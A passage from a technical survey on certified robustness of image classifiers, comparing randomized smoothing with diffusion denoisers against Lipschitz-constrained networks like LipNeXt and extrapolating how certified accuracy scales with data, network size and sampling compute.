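On CIFAR-10, the team also compared two classifiers behind the same 50M-parameter diffusion model. One is a 36M-parameter WideResNet trained only on CIFAR-10. The other is an 87M-parameter vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs. These are the certified accuracies in per cent, using the best noise level for each radius:

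| Classifier | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Vision transformer | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| WideResNet, fine-tuned | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

The transformer leads by five to seven points before both classifiers train briefly on denoised CIFAR-10 images. Afterward, it leads by about two points at the smaller radii and trails by about one at the larger ones. Most of its original advantage apparently came from handling the flaws in denoised images better, which the smaller network can learn to do.

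The fine-tuned WideResNet certifies 63.8% at a radius of 0.5 and used no outside photographs. The 512M-parameter LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42, even though it trained with generated images. Smoothing's lead here therefore can't come from outside data.

### Larger base networks

In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) replaced the denoiser and classifier with a single vision transformer. They pretrained it on ImageNet to represent an image nearly the same way at any noise level, then fine-tuned it on the class labels. The table shows its certified accuracy in per cent on 500 ImageNet test images, and the time to certify one image on a single GPU.

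| Network | Noisy copies | Time | Radius 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10,000 | 6 s | 62.6 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 27.0 | 22.0 |
| Base | 100,000 | 53 s | 63.0 | 45.6 | 34.8 | 28.0 | 22.6 |
| Deeper | 100,000 | 101 s | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | 25.0 |

Making the network deeper added 5.6 points at a radius of 1 but only one point at 0.5. Lei and colleagues also trained a smaller version and report that accuracy had not levelled off across the three sizes. This is encouraging, but three sizes are again too few to establish a scaling law.

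Comparisons between papers don't isolate the effect of size. When Lei and colleagues reran Carlini and colleagues' method with a smaller classifier, 81.35% accurate on clean images, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 fell from 54.3% to 41.4%. But *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports 54% at that radius with an 87M-parameter classifier, before any fine-tuning. The quality of a classifier's pretraining may matter more than its parameter count.

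Hedayatnia and colleagues then improved the result without enlarging either model. The diffusion model estimates the noise imperfectly, so the denoised image differs from the original. They adjusted the noise to raise the classifier's loss, which found the cases it handles worst, and fine-tuned the classifier on those cases. At a radius of 1, ordinary fine-tuning raised certified accuracy from 54% to 59%, and this version raised it to 64%. At a radius of 3, ordinary fine-tuning raised it from 13% to 22%, and this version raised it to 29%.

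The 64% is higher than the other ImageNet results above, but it comes from only 100 test images. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 73%, and the 54.3% from Carlini and colleagues is just below it.

### More training images

Prach and Lampert included smoothing in their experiments on training set size, using a small, unconstrained convolutional base network trained on noisy images with σ = 1/8. They report that its estimated robustness "does scale very well with the amount of data", up to a million generated images. The gains for their Lipschitz-constrained networks faded on the same images.

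The smoothed network kept improving, so poor image quality probably isn't the only reason the constrained networks' gains faded. This makes their limited capacity a more plausible cause, but the networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

The smoothing curve is an estimate, not a certificate, because Prach and Lampert took 1,000 noisy copies of each image and treated the observed vote shares as exact. At σ = 1/8, a radius of 36/255 requires a true share of about 87.1% if all the other votes go to one rival. With 1,000 votes, a class needs an observed share of about 90% for 99.9% confidence that its true share is high enough.

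The estimate therefore counts some images that 1,000 votes can't certify. With 100,000 votes, the observed share needed to certify an image falls to about 87.4%, so more sampling could certify most of these images. The overestimate is probably too small to explain the upward trend.

Carlini and colleagues list for comparison an earlier method that trains a network on attacks against its smoothed version. Additional data also raised this network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 67.4% to 74.9% at a radius of 0.25, but only from 38.3% to 39.6% at a radius of 1. BRONet, by contrast, gained more from generated images at larger radii.

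### How many votes a certificate takes

Suppose that all n noisy copies of an image get the same label. If the true share of that label is p, the chance of a unanimous vote is pⁿ. Allowing a failure probability of 0.001, the lowest share that the vote doesn't rule out satisfies pⁿ = 0.001, so

largest certifiable radius = σ·Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)).

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on the share | Largest radius |
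|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 4.35σ |

Going from 100 votes to 1,000 adds 0.96σ to the certified radius, while going from 100,000 to a million adds 0.54σ. The gains shrink because the normal distribution has thin tails, so a slightly larger radius requires a much smaller error rate.

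This ceiling accounts for the zeros in the ImageNet results of Carlini and colleagues. With 10,000 copies, the largest possible radius is 0.80 at σ = 0.25 and 1.60 at σ = 0.5, however good the base network is. Certifying a radius of 1 at σ = 0.25 would take about 218,000 unanimous votes. At σ = 0.5, an image can be certified at a radius of 1.5, just below the ceiling, only if at most three of its 10,000 votes go to other classes.

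Certifying a smaller radius takes far fewer votes. At σ = 0.5, about 300 unanimous votes certify a radius of 1, and 40 certify a radius of 0.5. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes an earlier scheme that tries to certify the target radius with 100 copies, then 1,000, then 10,000, then 120,000, and stops as soon as it succeeds. The four attempts have to share the allowed failure probability.

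In *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) found that using 10 to 100 times fewer samples commonly reduces the radius by only about 20%. By the formula, cutting the samples from 100,000 to 1,000 reduces the radius by 35% if the votes are unanimous and by about 14% if the winning class has 99% of them.

The returns can be even smaller for certified accuracy. In the experiments of Lei and colleagues, using ten times as many copies added at most one point at any radius and took nine times as long. The deeper network added up to 5.6 points and roughly doubled the time. Extra compute therefore improved accuracy much more when used for a better base network than for more copies, although the deeper network presumably also took more compute to train.

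### The compute bill for a whole test set

*RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 noisy copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. This requires 5 billion passes through the base network. If training on one image takes as much compute as three passes, the same compute could train the network for about 1,300 epochs on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy copies per second. At that speed, one GPU would need two weeks to certify all 10,000 test images with 100,000 copies each.

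Larger base networks multiply the compute needed for certification. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls standard smoothing computationally impractical for large models that take images and text, because each input needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples. The paper derives scaling laws for how the certified radius and accuracy depend on the number of samples, to help users certify with fewer. The compute available for certification therefore limits the size of the base network in practice, although smoothing sets no mathematical limit.

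Better denoising can also require more compute. Carlini and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy instead of once. At σ = 1, this raised the vision transformer's accuracy on denoised images from 50.8% to 54.0%, and the WideResNet's from 35.8% to 53.8%.

### Against deterministic certificates on ImageNet

At a radius of 1, the smoothing systems of Carlini et al., Lei et al. and Hedayatnia et al. certify 54.3%, 51.2% and 64% of their ImageNet test images, respectively, while the 2B-parameter LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. Several differences make this comparison unfair, and they favour smoothing for different reasons.

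LipNeXt's certificate is deterministic and takes one pass through the network. A smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and it covers an ideal majority vote over all possible noise, which a user can only approximate with a finite number of noisy copies of the input. Hu and colleagues argue that even this failure rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. Lowering the rate from 0.1% to 0.0001% takes only twice as many unanimous votes, but it never reaches zero.

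Hu and colleagues also point out that smoothing takes so much compute that most evaluations have used at most 1,000 test images. The results above, from samples of 100 to 1,000 images, could be off by several points, but a gap of about 30 points is much too large to be sampling error.

Carlini and colleagues also used a classifier pretrained on more than the standard ImageNet training set, while LipNeXt had no additional data. This difference doesn't explain most of the gap either. Lei and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet and certified 51.2%, and Cohen and colleagues certified 37% in 2019 without additional data.

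Smoothed classifiers still fall well short of the clean accuracy of their base networks. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues used is 88.6% accurate on its own, 34 points above the certified accuracy of its smoothed version at a radius of 1. Classifying noisy copies instead of the original image loses about 11 of those points. The other 23 come from images that the smoothed classifier gets right, but with too few votes to certify them at that radius.

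## What the trends predict when extended, and whether compute alone could reach clean accuracy

Certified accuracy has risen steadily with the number of training images and with the width of Lipschitz-constrained networks. Extrapolating these trends to clean accuracy gives a result that depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the measurements.

### Extending the data trend

Prach and Lampert certified about 62% of the CIFAR-10 test images after training on all 50,000 training images, and each doubling of the data had added about five percentage points. At that rate, 4.2 million images would bring certified accuracy to 94%, the clean accuracy of their ordinary network, and 10 million would bring it to 100%, so the gain per doubling must shrink before then.

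The table compares the straight line with two S-shaped curves. Both curves start at 10% (chance level), pass through 62% at 50,000 images and rise by five points per doubling at their steepest. They differ only in the accuracy at which they level off. All figures are certified accuracies in per cent.

| Training images | Straight line | S-curve, ceiling 100% | S-curve, ceiling 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
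| 781 | 32 | 34 | 34 |
| 3,125 | 42 | 42 | 43 |
| 12,500 | 52 | 52 | 53 |
| 50,000 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| 1.05M | 84 | 81 | 76 |
| 10M | 100 | 89 | 81 |
| 100M | 117 | 95 | 83 |

The three columns stay within two points of each other from 781 to 50,000 images, so it is hard to distinguish them using measurements in that range. At 10 million images they are 19 points apart. Reaching 94% takes about 70 million images if the ceiling is 100%, but no number of images is enough if the ceiling is 85%.

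*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the same problem for scaling laws in general, where many sets of constants fit the measurements almost equally well. The paper proposes finding all the near-optimal fits and reporting the range of their predictions at larger scales, instead of the prediction from a single curve. For certified accuracy, that range would be very wide.

### Why a million generated images fell short

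Prach and Lampert compare their trend with the network from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, which reached 78.1% with a million generated images. Their straight-line trend predicts 84% for that much data, so the network appears to fall about six points short.

The real shortfall is larger because the recipe's network started out stronger. It certified 69.2% with real images alone, and another 4.4 doublings at five points each would have taken it to 91%. The same generated images raised the certified accuracy of Hu and colleagues' 256M-parameter LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2%. The straight line predicts 95%, which is impossible because certified accuracy can't exceed the network's clean accuracy of 88.2%.

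A bend in the curve explains part of these shortfalls. The S-curve with a ceiling of 100% predicts 85% for the recipe's network and 88% for LipNeXt, which accounts for almost half of each shortfall. The S-curve with a ceiling of 85% predicts 79% and 81%, close to the measured values. But the network, rather than the data, may set such a ceiling. Doubling LipNeXt to 512M parameters raised certified accuracy to 81.7% with the same images, so network size explains at least 2.5 points of its shortfall.

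Image quality probably matters too. If the five-point rule holds for these stronger networks, the million generated images helped the recipe's network as much as about 120,000 new photographs would have, and helped LipNeXt as much as about 65,000. The S-curve with a ceiling of 100% gives higher figures, about 170,000 and 100,000. Generated images could plausibly help this much less than new photographs, because the generator was trained on only 50,000 photographs.

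All three explanations have some support, and no experiment so far separates them. An experiment that could would need fairly little compute. Researchers could train the generator on half of the CIFAR-10 photographs, then compare adding its images with adding the other half. Repeating this with several network sizes would show how much of the shortfall comes from each cause.

### Extending the width trend

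On 400 ImageNet classes, the 1B-parameter LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 51.7% and a certified accuracy of 30.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 1. If certified accuracy keeps rising by 1.8 points with each doubling of parameters, it would take 12 more doublings to reach 51.7%, or about 4 trillion parameters. One pass over the full ImageNet training set takes the 1B-parameter network 8.9 minutes on eight GPUs. If training time keeps growing in proportion to size, a pass would take the larger network 25 days on the same hardware.

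By then clean accuracy would have risen too, because it gains 2.7 points per doubling. The next table extends both measures in two ways, with figures in per cent. The S-curves, which level off at 100%, assume that each doubling changes the log-odds by a constant amount. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of images that count as successes to images that don't.

| Parameters | Clean, straight line | Certified, straight line | Clean, S-curve | Certified, S-curve |
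|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B (measured) | 52 | 30 | 52 | 30 |
| 16B | 63 | 37 | 62 | 38 |
| 4 trillion | 85 | 51 | 80 | 57 |
| 260 trillion | 101 | 62 | 89 | 69 |

On the straight lines, the gap between clean and certified accuracy grows from 22 points to 39, and clean accuracy passes 100%. On the S-curves, the gap widens a little and then starts to close. Both shapes fit the five networks in the sweep to within 0.3 points on all ten measured accuracies, so we can't tell from the sweep whether larger networks would eventually close the gap.

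Doubling the model to 2B parameters on all 1,000 ImageNet classes doesn't settle the question either, because the gap narrowed slightly at a radius of 1 and widened slightly at 36/255.

Hu and colleagues conclude that deterministic certification "can track modern scaling trends". The five even steps in their sweep support this for certified accuracy up to a billion parameters, a level of scaling that no earlier Lipschitz-constrained design had achieved. But their results give no reason to expect certified accuracy to catch up with clean accuracy at any model size someone could train.

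### What the adversarial scaling law has that certified training lacks

Adversarial training faces a similar problem of extrapolation, but with much better measurements.

| | Adversarial training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset sizes | 5M to 100M generated images | 48 to 50,000 photographs, then up to 1M generated images |
| Network sizes | Eight, from 6M to 316M parameters | Five, from 64M to 1B parameters |
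| One formula for size and data | Yes | None |
| Best split of a compute budget | Network and dataset grow at about the same rate | Unknown |
| Estimated plateau | About 90% with perfect images | Unknown |

The two certified trends can't be combined into one formula because they come from different networks, datasets and radii. None of the certified studies described above fits such a formula. Brau and colleagues (October 2026) cite the doubling rule for certified networks and the full scaling law for adversarially trained ones, but no joint law for certified accuracy.

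Nobody has reported the runs needed for even a rough estimate of how size and data interact in large networks. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 with 64M and 256M parameters on real images, and with 256M and 512M on real and generated images. Only the 256M network was trained both ways, so we can't tell whether doubling its size helps more when there are more images. Altstidl and colleagues varied size, data and training length together, but their networks were small and had stopped benefiting from additional images at about a million.

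A joint law for certified accuracy would also have to include the radius. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size on real CIFAR-10 images raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 and lowered it at 108/255, so a formula fitted at one radius can predict a gain at another where accuracy actually falls. It might be better to predict the distribution of margins, which determines certified accuracy at every radius.

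Large extrapolations remain uncertain even with a joint law. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their runs in three ways and compared the predicted losses at 10^25 FLOPs, about 7,000 times the compute of their record run. For images with an FID of 1.76, the predicted losses were 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, which their conversion from loss to accuracy turns into about 88%, 80% and 79%. The most optimistic prediction comes from a power law with no floor on the loss. These predictions span nine percentage points even with data from 233 combinations of network and dataset, so a fit to five certified networks can't be expected to give a narrower range.

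### What else is in the slopes

Other changes that came with network size are probably a bigger problem for the width trend than random error. Altstidl and colleagues estimated that a different random seed can move certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. If each of the five LipNeXt results had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the slope could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 points per doubling, and the estimate of 12 doublings could become anywhere from 9 to 19. But the five results lie within 0.2 points of a straight line, so the actual errors are likely much smaller.

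Doubling a network's parameters also roughly doubles the training time per epoch, and Hu and colleagues didn't train the smaller networks for longer to compensate. Some of the gain they attribute to size might therefore come from the extra compute, and a smaller network might achieve it with longer training. According to the adversarial scaling law, a network half the size can reach the same loss by training on more images, using only about 10% more compute.

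Training settings could also bias the slopes. Prach and Lampert chose each learning rate by training for 100 epochs, then usually trained the final networks for 3,000, with far more epochs for small subsets. If those settings suit the full dataset better than the small subsets, the networks trained on the subsets did worse than they could have, and the gain from data looks too large. Hu and colleagues took their training recipe from an earlier, smaller network. They note that larger models need lower learning rates, so a recipe that isn't adjusted for each size could bias the trend in either direction.

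Comparing networks from different papers mixes the effect of design with the effect of size. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255 without generated images, going from the 18M-parameter LOT network to the 256M-parameter LipNeXt gains 2.3 points per doubling of parameters, compared with 1.0 within LipNeXt. Comparing the same LOT network with the 236M-parameter CPL network would suggest that size has no effect.

Brau and colleagues raise a different concern, about the certificates. LipNeXt saves compute by training with low-precision numbers, so whether its Lipschitz constant really is 1 depends on the arithmetic used throughout training and certification. They don't report an error in LipNeXt's certificates, but independent checks would be especially useful because low precision helps make the largest networks practical to train.

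### Does a perfect robust classifier exist?

A trend can reach 100% only if some classifier is both accurate and robust on every image. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, argue that such a classifier exists whenever images of different classes are at least 2ε apart, where ε is the radius. If some are closer than that, every classifier has to give up some accuracy or some robustness.

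A short construction shows why the distance matters. Take two classes, A and B, and give each input the score

f(x) = ½·[distance to the nearest B − distance to the nearest A].

Moving x by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. For an image in A, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2ε, so the score is at least ε. The score therefore can't change sign within a distance of ε, so the prediction is certified. The same argument works for B with the signs reversed.

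Photographs seem to satisfy the condition easily at small radii. Prach and Lampert's measurements imply that the nearest training image to a CIFAR-10 test image is typically 8 or 9 away in the ℓ2 norm, while 2ε is only 0.28 at a radius of 36/255. A few pairs with different labels could still be very close, which would lower the ceiling slightly.

The construction is also a nearest-neighbour classifier over every possible image of both classes, which no realistic training set could contain. As in the hypercube problem, the fact that a perfect classifier exists is little evidence that a network could learn one from the data we have.

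### Humans and the accuracy–robustness trade-off

Several papers have argued that accuracy and robustness conflict. They construct data on which a classifier can be very accurate or reasonably robust, but not both. Prach and Lampert reply that people are usually both accurate and robust, so image classification can't be a problem of that kind.

The reply is convincing at small radii. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 0.65 on the 0–255 brightness scale. An ImageNet perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1, spread the same way, changes each value by about the same amount. An attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels, but it's hard to imagine that turning a horse into a dog.

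At larger radii the argument is weaker. Human robustness can't be certified, and the evidence for it comes mostly from images designed to fool networks. Like empirical robust accuracy, that evidence gives only an upper bound on robustness. At the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked images no longer fit their labels. They also cite work by Gaziv and colleagues in which perturbations with a small ℓ2 norm fooled people on high-resolution ImageNet pictures, so switching to the ℓ2 norm doesn't automatically avoid the problem.

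Images that no longer fit their labels don't set a strict mathematical limit on certified accuracy, though. The benchmark keeps the original label, so a classifier that still calls the altered horse a horse is scored as correct. If the classes are 2ε apart, such a classifier exists. But it would have to disagree with people about what the picture shows, and a network that learns to classify images as people do would probably make the same mistake.

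In practice, current networks trade accuracy for robustness, as Prach and Lampert saw when they varied the loss function. But these networks were trained on 50,000 images with current methods, so the best compromise so far is not necessarily the best possible.

### How much a better certificate could add

Certified accuracy also falls short because some robust images lack a proof. The recipe's network has 78.1% certified accuracy at 36/255 and is 82.3% accurate under attack, so missing proofs lower its certified accuracy by at most about four points. Hu and colleagues list a network of the same basic design with the same certified accuracy and a clean accuracy of 86.7%.

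Taking these figures together, the 22 points between 78.1% and 100% divide roughly as follows:

- About 13 points are images that the network misclassifies without any attack.
- Another 4 are images that an attack can change.
- At most 4 are images that may be robust but lack a certificate.

Most of the shortfall at this radius comes from ordinary misclassification by a constrained network. At larger radii, looseness in the certificate could account for more of it, because far more images are classified correctly but not certified.

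Brau and colleagues explain that the certificate is loose in the two-class case because it treats the network's score as the distance to the decision boundary, and a score whose slope is less than 1 grows more slowly than that distance. Some researchers have designed networks whose score has a slope of exactly 1 near the boundary, so the certified radius there equals the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Closing this part of the gap may therefore depend more on the network's design than on its size.

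The constraint does not rule out accurate classifiers in principle either. Brau and colleagues report that Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that Lipschitz-constrained residual networks can approximate every function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 as closely as desired, including the score constructed above. The proof covers networks with a single output, but a classifier with ten classes normally has several. Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent result for that case.

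### Using more compute on the same photographs

If the set of photographs is fixed, extra compute can go into longer training, more generated images or a larger network. The gains from the first two have already levelled off in small networks.

Larger networks face a limit of their own, which *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes for ordinary training without any robustness requirement. Suppose that a network of N parameters trains for as long as it likes on D distinct examples. Apart from any constant floor, the paper models the remaining loss as

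a/N^α + c·N^γ/D^δ.

The first term falls as the network gains capacity, and the second rises as it overfits. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best size,

N* = (αa·D^δ/(γc))^(1/(α+γ)),

which depends on the number of examples but not on the compute. Past a certain budget, training a larger network on the same data therefore makes the result worse.

Certified networks show signs of the same effect, since enlarging LipNeXt lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 on real CIFAR-10 images but raised it slightly with generated ones. The best size seems to be smaller when there are fewer images or the radius is larger, though two comparisons aren't enough to establish a formula.

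The most favourable case for compute is the smallest radius with generated images, where doubling LipNeXt to 512M parameters raised certified accuracy by 2.5 points to 81.7%. If every further doubling also added 2.5 points, it would take seven doublings, to about 60 billion parameters, to reach 99%, which is about what an ordinary network achieves on clean images. If the gain were constant in log-odds instead, it would take between 19 and 20 doublings and almost 400 trillion parameters. At a radius of 108/255, it would take 48 doublings even if the gain in percentage points stayed constant.

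A model with the estimated 60 billion parameters is within reach of current hardware, but the estimate rests on one pair of runs. In those runs, clean accuracy rose by 4.5 points, more than certified accuracy did, so the gap between them widened. On CIFAR-100, the same doubling added 4.0 points of certified accuracy and 1.5 points of clean accuracy, so the gap narrowed. Neither result is a reliable basis for a forecast.

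The evidence therefore suggests that compute alone will not reach clean accuracy, at least with current methods and a fixed set of photographs. The evidence against combining compute with new photographs is much weaker, because none of the Lipschitz-constrained networks described above trained on more than about 1.3 million real images, the size of the standard ImageNet training set. Hu and colleagues name large collections of captioned images as the next step for LipNeXt, and Prach and Lampert expect the best results from scaling data and compute together.

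Brau and colleagues are more cautious about data, writing that it is "likely not one that can be scaled indefinitely". They cite the logarithmic growth of certified accuracy and the 10^30 FLOPs that adversarial training would need to approach its plateau, but the FLOPs estimate is for a different norm and a much larger perturbation. Logarithmic growth at five points per doubling of the data is quite fast, since going from 62% to 94% would take only 84 times as many images. The better reasons for caution are that growth must slow and that generated images seem to improve accuracy far less than photographs do.

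### Certification without full coverage

Mangal and colleagues also doubt that scale alone will solve the problem, but their argument concerns ordinary training. Adversarial examples are almost by design unlike anything that occurs naturally, so a model can keep improving on natural images without becoming robust. The largest models of 2023 were still vulnerable. Their argument doesn't conflict with LipNeXt's results, because LipNeXt's training directly rewards large margins.

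They argue that certification is useful even if the gap doesn't close. If the classes are far enough apart and the true labels are robust, certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against any attack within the radius, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Empirical robust accuracy can fall whenever someone finds a better attack, as happened to MeanSparse on RobustBench.

They also favour building certification into training over verifying finished networks. In one example they cite, the best verifiers needed up to five minutes per image to settle 80% of cases on a small adversarially trained network. A Lipschitz certificate takes one pass, which is fast enough to check every prediction while a system is running. The system can then reject any input it can't certify, or pass it to a person.

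With the 512M-parameter LipNeXt at a radius of 36/255, such a system would accept and correctly classify 81.7% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images. It would also accept some images that the network confidently misclassifies. How useful the system is depends on how hard it is to handle the rejected images another way.
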